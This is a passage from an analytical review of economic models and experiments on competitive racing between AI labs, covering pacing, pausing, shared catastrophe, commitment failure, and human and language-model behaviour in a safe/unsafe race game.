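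At a hazard of 0.3, the firms have no collective action problem, because both prefer the race and would refuse a binding agreement to pace. Others who would suffer in the disaster might want them to slow down, but the firms count only their own lost profits, as in the external harm explanation. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted losses to society.

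Under the same formulas, a monopolist's profit grows at the full rate α, so with a hazard of 0.9, pacing is worth 1/(3 − 1) = 0.5 to it and racing is worth 1/(3 − 2 + 0.9) = 0.526. It would therefore race, even though two competitors could both pace at the same hazard. When two firms advance together, each one's progress cancels part of the other's gain, so they lose less by slowing down together. This result depends on how the model represents profit, but it suggests that a lab would not necessarily be careful if its competitors disappeared.

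Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the first cutoff falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and the second from 1.0 to 0.4, because firms that match the pace of safety research give up less speed. Pacing could then last at a hazard of 0.3, and at 0.9 it would be the only one of the two strategies to last.

Pausing gets harder the longer firms put it off. In the strategy that Fudenberg and Koh construct, two tied firms above the threshold will pause to let safety catch up only if the pause is short, because existing models stay dangerous in the meantime and profits don't grow. At a hazard of 0.9, the longest pause they would accept works out at about 0.12 units of time. When *g* is 0.5, racing takes firms away from the threshold as fast as pausing brings them back, so firms that have raced past the threshold for longer than that would rather keep racing. At a hazard of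 1.2, the limit is still only about 0.19.

The model assumes a known threshold below which there is no danger. Real labs have no such threshold, and they disagree about how far their capabilities are already ahead of safety. The model also assumes that the threshold rises at the same speed whatever the firms do, but much alignment research happens inside the labs, on their own AI systems.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

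In the analysis so far, each firm immediately sees what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh also consider what happens if a new model stays hidden for a time *L* before its developer deploys it. A firm that secretly starts racing then gains ground while its rival is still pacing. By the time the rival notices and starts racing too, the first firm has a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*, which it keeps.

With a hazard of 0.9, cheating pays as follows.

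| Time before the rival finds out | Value of cheating | Value of continuing to pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.345 | 0.400 |
| 0.3 | 0.382 | 0.400 |
| 0.61 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.410 | 0.400 |

If the delay is longer than about 0.61, joint pacing breaks down. At that point, a firm that cheats has a lead of about 0.3, which makes its profit about 36% higher than if its rival had raced from the start, just enough to compensate for the danger. Both firms still prefer joint pacing to joint racing, but each would now cheat on a rival that paced, so secrecy has turned an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

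Better information would help only in this middle range. At a hazard of 0.3, pacing doesn't last even with full openness, and at 1.2 it can last despite any delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest using embedded evaluators to shorten the delay. To do that, an evaluator would have to tell rivals how capable a lab's unreleased models are, which is close to the material that Anthropic removed from METR's report.

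In this version, a hidden model earns nothing and poses no danger until its developer deploys it. This assumption leaves out the danger from labs using unreleased models to build newer models.

An earlier paper, Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), studies two firms that can stop but never restart. It starts from the Davos discussion between Hassabis and Amodei. In the model, the danger comes only from pushing the technology further, so it ends when both firms have stopped.

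If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, the race has a limit. At some level of technology, a firm whose rival has just stopped would want to stop too, because the extra profit from going further no longer justifies the hazard. Either firm can therefore stop at that point and know that the other will follow. Competition can still make that level much higher. In one of the paper's examples, firms stop at a hazard rate of 0.3 if their market shares don't depend on who is ahead, but continue to 0.8 if shares depend moderately on relative capability.

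If firms are too slow to learn that a rival has stopped, they may race forever, which makes disaster certain. A firm that stopped would lose ground for so long before its rival noticed that stopping wouldn't be worth it.

Fudenberg and Koh then add mistrust by supposing that each firm thinks its rival may be the kind that never stops. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms might stop at once or race until disaster. With high trust, two sensible firms are very unlikely to race forever. But at moderate trust, as detection gets faster, outcomes can get worse before they get better. If a firm will quickly learn that its rival has stopped, it loses little by waiting for the rival to go first, and if both wait, neither stops. Two labs that both adopted Anthropic's Appendix A could get stuck in the same way.

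These results concern different facts from the ones Armstrong and colleagues studied, so the two are compatible even though they look opposed. A lab that knows a rival is only slightly behind will see that being careful could let the rival overtake it. If it also knows that the rival has stopped, the size of its lead matters much less. An inspector who reports how capable each lab's models are, but not whether the lab is holding back, could therefore do harm.

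### When the catastrophe cancels out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the much bleaker conclusion that the size of the catastrophe has no effect on whether competitors race. Tan models two players who could each deploy artificial general intelligence, which works as intended with probability π. The first to deploy gets nearly all of a prize *V* and pays an investment cost *I*. If the system fails, both players lose *D*.

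If the follower gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are:

- Deploy first: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- Let the rival deploy first: −(1 − π)*D*

The expected loss, (1 − π)*D*, appears in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. The player therefore deploys whenever π*V* − *I* is positive.

In one example, the prize is 100, the investment is 10 and the chance of success is 80%. If each player would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe, the leader's expected loss is 130 and the follower's is 200. Deploying first is better by 70, although both players would be better off if nobody deployed. If each player would lose 10,000, the expected losses are 1,930 and 2,000, and the difference is still 70. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of prizes for which players deploy at an expected loss. This range grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

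Tan's result depends on the assumption, built into the follower's payoff, that the rival will deploy anyway and will be no safer. A player that waits therefore faces the same chance of catastrophe as one that deploys, so holding back protects nobody. In Fudenberg and Koh's September model, a firm with a lead can reduce the danger by slowing down, and its rival may slow down in response. Their firms are in the situation Tan describes only when they are level and each is sure that the other will keep racing.

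Tan's result depends heavily on the certainty that if one player waits, the other will deploy. Suppose instead that the other deploys with probability *q*, and otherwise nobody does. With a catastrophe of 1,000, the expected loss is 200*q* from waiting and 130 from deploying, so a player should wait if *q* is below 0.65. With a catastrophe of 10,000, it should wait if *q* is below 0.965. A worse catastrophe therefore makes restraint much easier to sustain, and its size doesn't affect the decision only when *q* is exactly 1. Tan cites a 2025 RAND study that similarly found that mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that the study describes players who have yet to start, whereas in a race already under way the rival's acceleration is the default.

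That may fairly describe the last weeks before somebody deploys a decisive system. It fits the labs of 2026 less well, because Anthropic and OpenAI each held back models for a time and no rival immediately won everything. Tan also treats the race as mainly between the United States and China, where it is more plausible that the rival won't wait and that the winner takes everything.

Of these models, Tan's best represents a sincere belief that taking part lowers the risk. Suppose a lab thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. The catastrophe no longer cancels out of the lab's decision, because deploying first now reduces the danger. If the catastrophe counts as a loss of 1,000, this adds 100 to the gain from going first, raising it from 70 to 170. If it counts as a loss of 10,000, this adds 1,000. So the more a lab worries about disaster, the more reason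 it has to hurry, as long as it thinks it is the safer one. If two labs each believe this about themselves, both will hurry, though at least one is wrong. Tan cites Amodei, Musk and Altman as examples of people who have reasoned this way.

Tan predicts that a limited accident would not slow the race, because it raises *D* without changing who gets the prize. The Hugging Face break-in was roughly this kind of accident. It contributed to the calls for pacing, which is slight evidence against the prediction, but the release record shows no clear slowdown.

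Tan considers two remedies that would change the payoffs directly. One is a deposit that a developer forfeits if it deploys a system without a safety certificate. To make the developer's private choice match the socially best one, the deposit would have to be twice each player's loss from the catastrophe, which Tan admits nobody could pay. The other is to share the prize. With the numbers above and a catastrophe loss of 1,000, the loser of the race would have to receive about 49% of the prize. Tan thinks inspections would calm the early part of the race but might cause a sprint at the end, when a lagging player learns that its rival is about to deploy.

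### More labs and a bigger prize

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that each divide a limited budget between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry spends more on speed and less on safety. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. In an interview published by UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explained, much as Tan does, that a firm will suffer in a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

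The critical market size also affects what governments should do about computing power. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but its effect on how dangerous AGI is when it arrives reverses at the critical size. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because they can spend more on both speed and safety, so limiting computing power in that case could make AGI more dangerous.

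Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that commitment devices can help in some circumstances. If one firm can credibly commit to moving slowly, its rivals should slow down too. Bueno de Mesquita adds that a firm may call for regulation simply because common rules would relieve the pressure on it to cut safety, as the collective action explanation predicts.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, November 2026) tries to quantify the race. In its model, three labs go through a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when AI surpasses human experts in every scientific field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. A lab that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

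| | Share of computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, with a prize that doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule chosen to maximise the labs' joint payoff | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| The best common rule that delays takeoff by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
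| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The common rule nearly stops capability research. Takeoff still finishes because computing power doubles every six months in the model, so even the tiny share left for capability research eventually becomes a lot of computing. The version that caps the slowdown at 12 months is more relevant to what Amodei proposed, since the lead over China would limit how long American labs could slow down. Even that delay would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 47%.

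Gan explains the difference by calculating how much a month's delay must reduce the cumulative hazard (the danger added up over the whole period) before labs will accept it. Under a common rule every lab waits, so none loses its place, and delay only postpones the rewards, which are discounted at 0.25% a month. The industry therefore accepts a month's delay if it lowers the hazard by more than 0.25%. One of three labs deciding alone counts only a third of the hazard that its own delay removes, so it requires a reduction three times as large, or 0.75%. Delay also lowers its chance of winning the prize, which adds another 7.5 percentage points to the required reduction. It therefore waits only if a month's delay reduces the hazard by about 8.3%, 33 times the industry's requirement.

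Competition for the prize appears to contribute more to the risk from racing than the shared danger does, but its share depends on which is removed first. Making the prize independent of speed first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule. If labs first have to bear the full hazard they create, removing the contest for the prize closes only 39% of the gap. The average across the two orders is 65%, but it falls to 44% when Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed instead of 75%.

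These figures are illustrative, not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from an example by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios of AI development. Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research. The model therefore can't show that labs race this fast, only that the contest must be strong if they do. The calibration fails if takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, or if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers have been 5% to 10%, but the questions were broader and didn't assume a takeoff at full speed.

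Restraint by one lab achieves fairly little in Gan's model. If one lab cuts its capability research to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57%. That reduction is about a quarter of what the same rule would achieve if it bound all three labs. With these numbers, the other labs don't respond to a very small cut, and with a smaller prize they would speed up. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful that one firm's restraint would lead others to slow down. Gan's results support this for large cuts but not for something like a six-week delay.

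Extra safety work can also lead labs to race faster, an effect that doesn't appear in Fudenberg and Koh's September model. When Gan raises the share of computing power each lab devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, racing labs feel able to raise capability research from 50% to 75%. The probability of catastrophe still falls, to about 54%. Gan argues that the audits in the White House accord could have the same effect. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress encourages restraint because firms can respond to each other and have a safe speed to settle on, while Gan's labs choose one research share for the whole period.

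Gan also finds that labs would slow to the pace of the common rule if all of them published every discovery immediately. No lab could get ahead, so each would take into account the full danger of advancing their shared frontier. Anthropic, by contrast, kept its capabilities research private to avoid speeding up the field. Both policies can make sense, because Gan's result requires every lab to publish everything immediately. A lab that published alone would mostly help its rivals catch up, and foreign developers, which the model omits, could use the results too.

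### What the models can and cannot explain

All the models can represent a collective action problem, though for the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model it disappears when the hazard is low. The models differ more in what else they can represent.

| Model | An important omission | Explanations it can represent besides a collective action problem |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Any chance to respond to what a rival does | None directly |
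| Fudenberg and Koh, with a rising safety threshold | Danger from models that a lab uses only internally | External harm; commitment failure, in part |
| Fudenberg and Koh, with permanent stops | Restarting after a pause | Mistrust of rivals, which makes the collective action problem worse |
| Tan | The possibility that a rival will wait | Sincere belief; external harm |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Work that makes a model both safer and more capable | Commitment failure, in part |
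| Gan | Labs that change course during the race, and their revenue from customers | External harm; commitment failure, in part |

Developers who count only their own losses leave external harm out of their decisions. Gan's common rule, for instance, maximises the labs' expected gains without counting anyone else's losses in a catastrophe. The labs could agree on it and still accept more risk than the public would want.

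None of the models includes recruits, customers or regulators, so none can represent signalling to those groups, and a lab's public warnings would have no effect in the models. *Racing to Ruin* comes closest, because its firms mistrust each other and a firm would benefit from convincing its rival that it is willing to stop. But the firms can't send messages, so a firm can convince its rival only by stopping.

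Gan's model partly captures commitment failure, since a lab that had promised to follow the common rule would gain by breaking its promise. The labs' history is slightly different, because Anthropic's promise to pause became harder to keep as its models improved. This can't happen in Fudenberg and Koh's worked example, where profits grow with capability but the proportional gain from racing stays the same, so firms that are willing to pace today will always be willing.

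They also prove a more general result that allows the temptation to change. When the hazard is not too high, two firms on the threshold can pace permanently only if pacing is worth at least as much as racing at every level of capability they will later reach. Suppose pacing is better for both firms now, but both can see that a much more capable system would bring a prize too large to resist. Permanent pacing is then impossible from the start, even though neither has any reason to race yet. The firms might still pace for a while, but neither could credibly promise to do so forever.

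## How people and AI models behave in race experiments

The firms in these models calculate perfectly and care only about their payoffs. Experiments show what people do when they face a similar temptation. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paid people to play rival companies in a technology race. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that finds research participants, and 340 finished. (Han had funding from the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter.)

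### The rules of the race

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also paid more straight away. Each player earned 1 unit if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever had taken more steps won 100 units, and players who tied got 50 each. A winner, but not a loser, could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

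Suppose the maximum is 60% and the race ends after five rounds. In round 1, A chooses Unsafe and B chooses Safe, so A leads by 1.5 steps to 1. If both choose Safe from then on, A keeps the half-step lead and wins the whole prize, at a 12% risk of a setback. But B can see A's move and may respond by choosing Unsafe in round 2. If A chooses Safe in that round, they are level at 2.5 steps. The table shows average earnings after allowing for setbacks.

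| Choices over five rounds | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe | 55 | 55 |
| A Unsafe in round 1, otherwise both Safe | 93.6 | 4.6 |
| A Unsafe in round 1, B Unsafe in round 2, otherwise both Safe | 49.3 | 49.3 |
| Both always Unsafe | 24 | 24 |

A single Unsafe move is very tempting if the rival doesn't respond in kind. If the rival does, both end up slightly worse off than if neither had chosen Unsafe, and if both keep choosing it, they lose more than half their earnings. With a maximum of 10%, however, players who always make the same choice face no collective action problem. Over an average race of nine rounds, two players who always choose Unsafe earn 61.2 each, compared with 59 if they always choose Safe.

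### What the players did

After the first round, players chose Unsafe 58% of the time. The rate was 64% when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% when it was 60% or 90%. A winner in the 90% group who chose Unsafe at that rate had about an even chance of losing everything.

Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han registered a prediction that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%. They found no difference. One reason may be that the maximum applies only to players who never choose Safe. In the example above, A's single Unsafe move carries an 18% risk in the 90% group, and A still earns 87.2 on average.

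The higher rate in the 10% group is weak evidence that risk matters. Fernández Domingos and Han added that group after seeing the first results, and 69% of its members came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group. Once they adjusted for nationality and other personal characteristics, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant.

They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions. The table shows how several factors changed the odds of an Unsafe choice (the chance of Unsafe divided by the chance of Safe). The estimates come from slightly different versions of the same analysis.

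| Factor | Odds of choosing Unsafe multiplied by | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The rival chose Unsafe in the last round | 2.4 | 1.9 to 3.0 |
| Each further step behind, after both chose Safe | 1.3 | 1.0 to 1.8 |
| The player chose Unsafe in round 1 | 1.3 | 1.1 to 1.7 |
| Each step up a six-point scale of willingness to take risks | 1.0 | 0.9 to 1.0 |

A player otherwise equally likely to choose either option had about a 70% chance of choosing Unsafe if the rival had just done so. The last row comes from a separate task before the race, in which people chose among options ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to a coin flip between 2 and 70. Fernández Domingos and Han found that these choices predicted almost nothing about how people would race.

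The effect of a rival's move may be smaller than 2.4. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the figure was about 1.9. It was 1.3 in another analysis that gave each pair its own baseline, with an interval that just included no effect. Some pairs may have been more reckless than others throughout. But a pair that escalated early and never calmed down would look the same, so the analysis with separate baselines may also miss some real retaliation.

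The evidence on falling behind, the effect in the study's title, is weaker. The effect barely reached statistical significance, and only when both players had just chosen Safe. When Fernández Domingos and Han pooled all situations, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, but not significantly. Cause and effect are hard to separate because choosing Unsafe is also how players get ahead. None of these patterns was part of the registered plan, so another experiment should test them before anyone relies on them.

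### Language models in the same race

A month later, a team that included both researchers had language models play the same game. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared 340 people with seven models, each of which played against a copy of itself. Five of the seven were cheaper versions with names such as "nano" and "Flash-Lite", although the paper's subtitle refers to frontier models. Claude Opus 5 was the strongest.

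| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Hardly responded to the level of risk |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | The rival's last move was the best predictor |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Almost always Unsafe at a maximum risk of 10%, almost never at 90% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | No steady response to risk |
| People | 56% | The rival's last move was the best predictor |
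| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% | Fewer Unsafe choices as the risk rose |

GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average but did not behave like a person. The rival's last move was the best predictor of people's choices but barely helped predict the model's. Opus 5's average of 33% implies that it also chose Safe almost every time at 60%. If so, it raced only when racing left both players better off, as two players who could trust each other completely would. Playing against a copy of itself may have made this easier.

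People also varied much more than the models. Pham and colleagues sorted the games by their sequences of moves and found 11 common patterns. People used all 11, while two of them covered every game that Opus 5 played and 93% of Sonnet 5's. This difference is less surprising given that 60 records from one model are more like one person playing repeatedly than like 60 people.

Instructions greatly changed the models' choices. Pham and colleagues told some models how much risk their company's executive liked to take, on a six-level scale. Moving from the most cautious level to the most risk-seeking raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A model's usual rate is therefore a poor guide to what it would do for a company that told it to win.

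For races with three to five players, Pham and colleagues reported results for only two models, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano.

| Players | GPT-5-nano: Unsafe choices | GPT-5.4-nano: Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 84% |
| 4 | 27% | 87% |
| 5 | 22% | 84% |

Neither model chose Unsafe steadily more often as the number of rivals grew. This is weak evidence against the theory that more competitors make a race more dangerous, because the payoffs also changed. If everyone chose Safe, each player earned 0.33 a round in a three-player race but lost 0.2 a round in a five-player race. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe more often when it was last (33%) than when leading or tied for the lead (20%), but this pattern reversed when its instructions described an executive who liked risk.

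It is also uncertain how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail on Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. Opus 5 would probably do much better, but sensible-looking moves don't prove that a model kept track of the race. Pham and colleagues also warn against treating "Safe" and "Unsafe" choices as a measure of how safe a model is in general.

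### From a £2 prize to a company

The human experiment gives some support to the collective action explanation. In the 60% and 90% groups, two players who always chose Safe would have earned far more than two who always chose Unsafe, yet most choices were Unsafe. Players also tended to follow their rival's last move, as people might if they were willing to hold back but didn't want to be exploited. If labs behave similarly, one company's haste or visible restraint could encourage the same in others.

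The game's rules differ from the labs' situation in ways that matter for the other explanations. Unlike Gan's model, this experiment has a contest for a prize but no shared danger. The worst that could happen was that a winner lost their own money. A loser was completely safe, however recklessly either player had behaved, whereas no lab could escape a global catastrophe by coming second. In the 90% group, a player facing a rival who always chose Unsafe could earn about 17 units over nine rounds by staying half a step behind, compared with 7 for a tie.

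Players risked only their own earnings, so the experiment can't test whether companies race because other people bear the harm. Players took large risks, but they might have taken more with a stranger's earnings, or fewer if they had felt guilty about it. The experiment also can't test whether companies race because they sincerely believe a careful winner could prevent a wider disaster, since the game had no such disaster. Players couldn't send messages, make promises or sign contracts, so the experiment can't test signalling or commitment failure either.

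The stakes were also small. Participants received £2 for about 20 minutes and could earn a bonus of up to £5. The 100-unit prize was worth £2, and A's first Unsafe move in the example was worth an extra 77p on average. People may gamble with 77p to make a dull task more interesting. A chief executive has far more to gain and lose, and has a board, lawyers and months to think. But the players knew exactly how far ahead their rival was and how much risk the rival had taken, while labs don't know either of these things about each other.

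Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the risk-taking was due to competition. In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of competition on a much larger scale. They had 45 research teams each design an experiment with a competitive and a non-competitive version, most of them about cheating, generosity or giving to charity, and ran them all with 18,123 people in total. Competition made moral behaviour slightly worse on average, by less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

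The results also varied between designs much more than chance would explain. If the true effects follow a bell curve with the average and spread that Huber and colleagues estimated, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten. A single race game, with one set of payoffs, is therefore weak evidence about competition in general.

### Shared disasters and broken promises

Other experiments include some features that the race game lacks. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), 240 people played in groups of six. Each had $40 and could pay into a common fund over ten rounds. If the fund ended below a threshold, everyone in the group lost 90% of their remaining money. Players could announce how much they meant to give, but the announcements were not binding.

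When groups knew the threshold was $120, they gave $119 on average and had a 90% chance of avoiding the disaster. When it could be anywhere from $0 to $240, they gave $101 and their chance fell to 42%. Most of that fall came from the wider range of possible thresholds, since even $120 would have given them only a 50% chance. But uncertainty also changed how people behaved. Groups that knew the threshold gave roughly what they had pledged, while groups that didn't know it gave less than they had pledged.

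People therefore kept unenforced promises when they could see exactly what keeping them would achieve. Nobody knows how capable AI must be to become catastrophic, so a lab's pledge is more like a promise made in the version of the game with an uncertain threshold. Halfway through the game, Hurlstone and colleagues told some groups that the threshold was within 10% of $120, and those groups then gave as much as the groups that had known it from the start. Telling groups only that it was within 30% made no significant difference. If labs respond similarly, precise tests for dangerous capabilities would increase cooperation more than general warnings would, though a climate game is only an analogy.

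Role-playing games come closer to the labs' situation but are much less controlled. In Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and technology companies that compete to build transformative AI, and they can negotiate, spy and act in secret. One team's unsafe system can ruin the outcome for everyone. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes patterns from 43 games between 2020 and 2024, four of them with groups from AI companies. Teams playing companies stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority in their own plans. Some left safety research until the end or tried to get governments to pay for it. In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology together, the organisers privately asked each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one well-resourced team cheated.

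This resembles both signalling and commitment failure, and most of the games included some players with expert knowledge of AI. But the evidence is the recollections of three organisers, who had completed written records for only 17 of the 43 sessions. They had also helped design the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, so the racing is unsurprising. The secret cheating is more informative because the players chose it, although people may break a promise more readily in a game that ends that afternoon.
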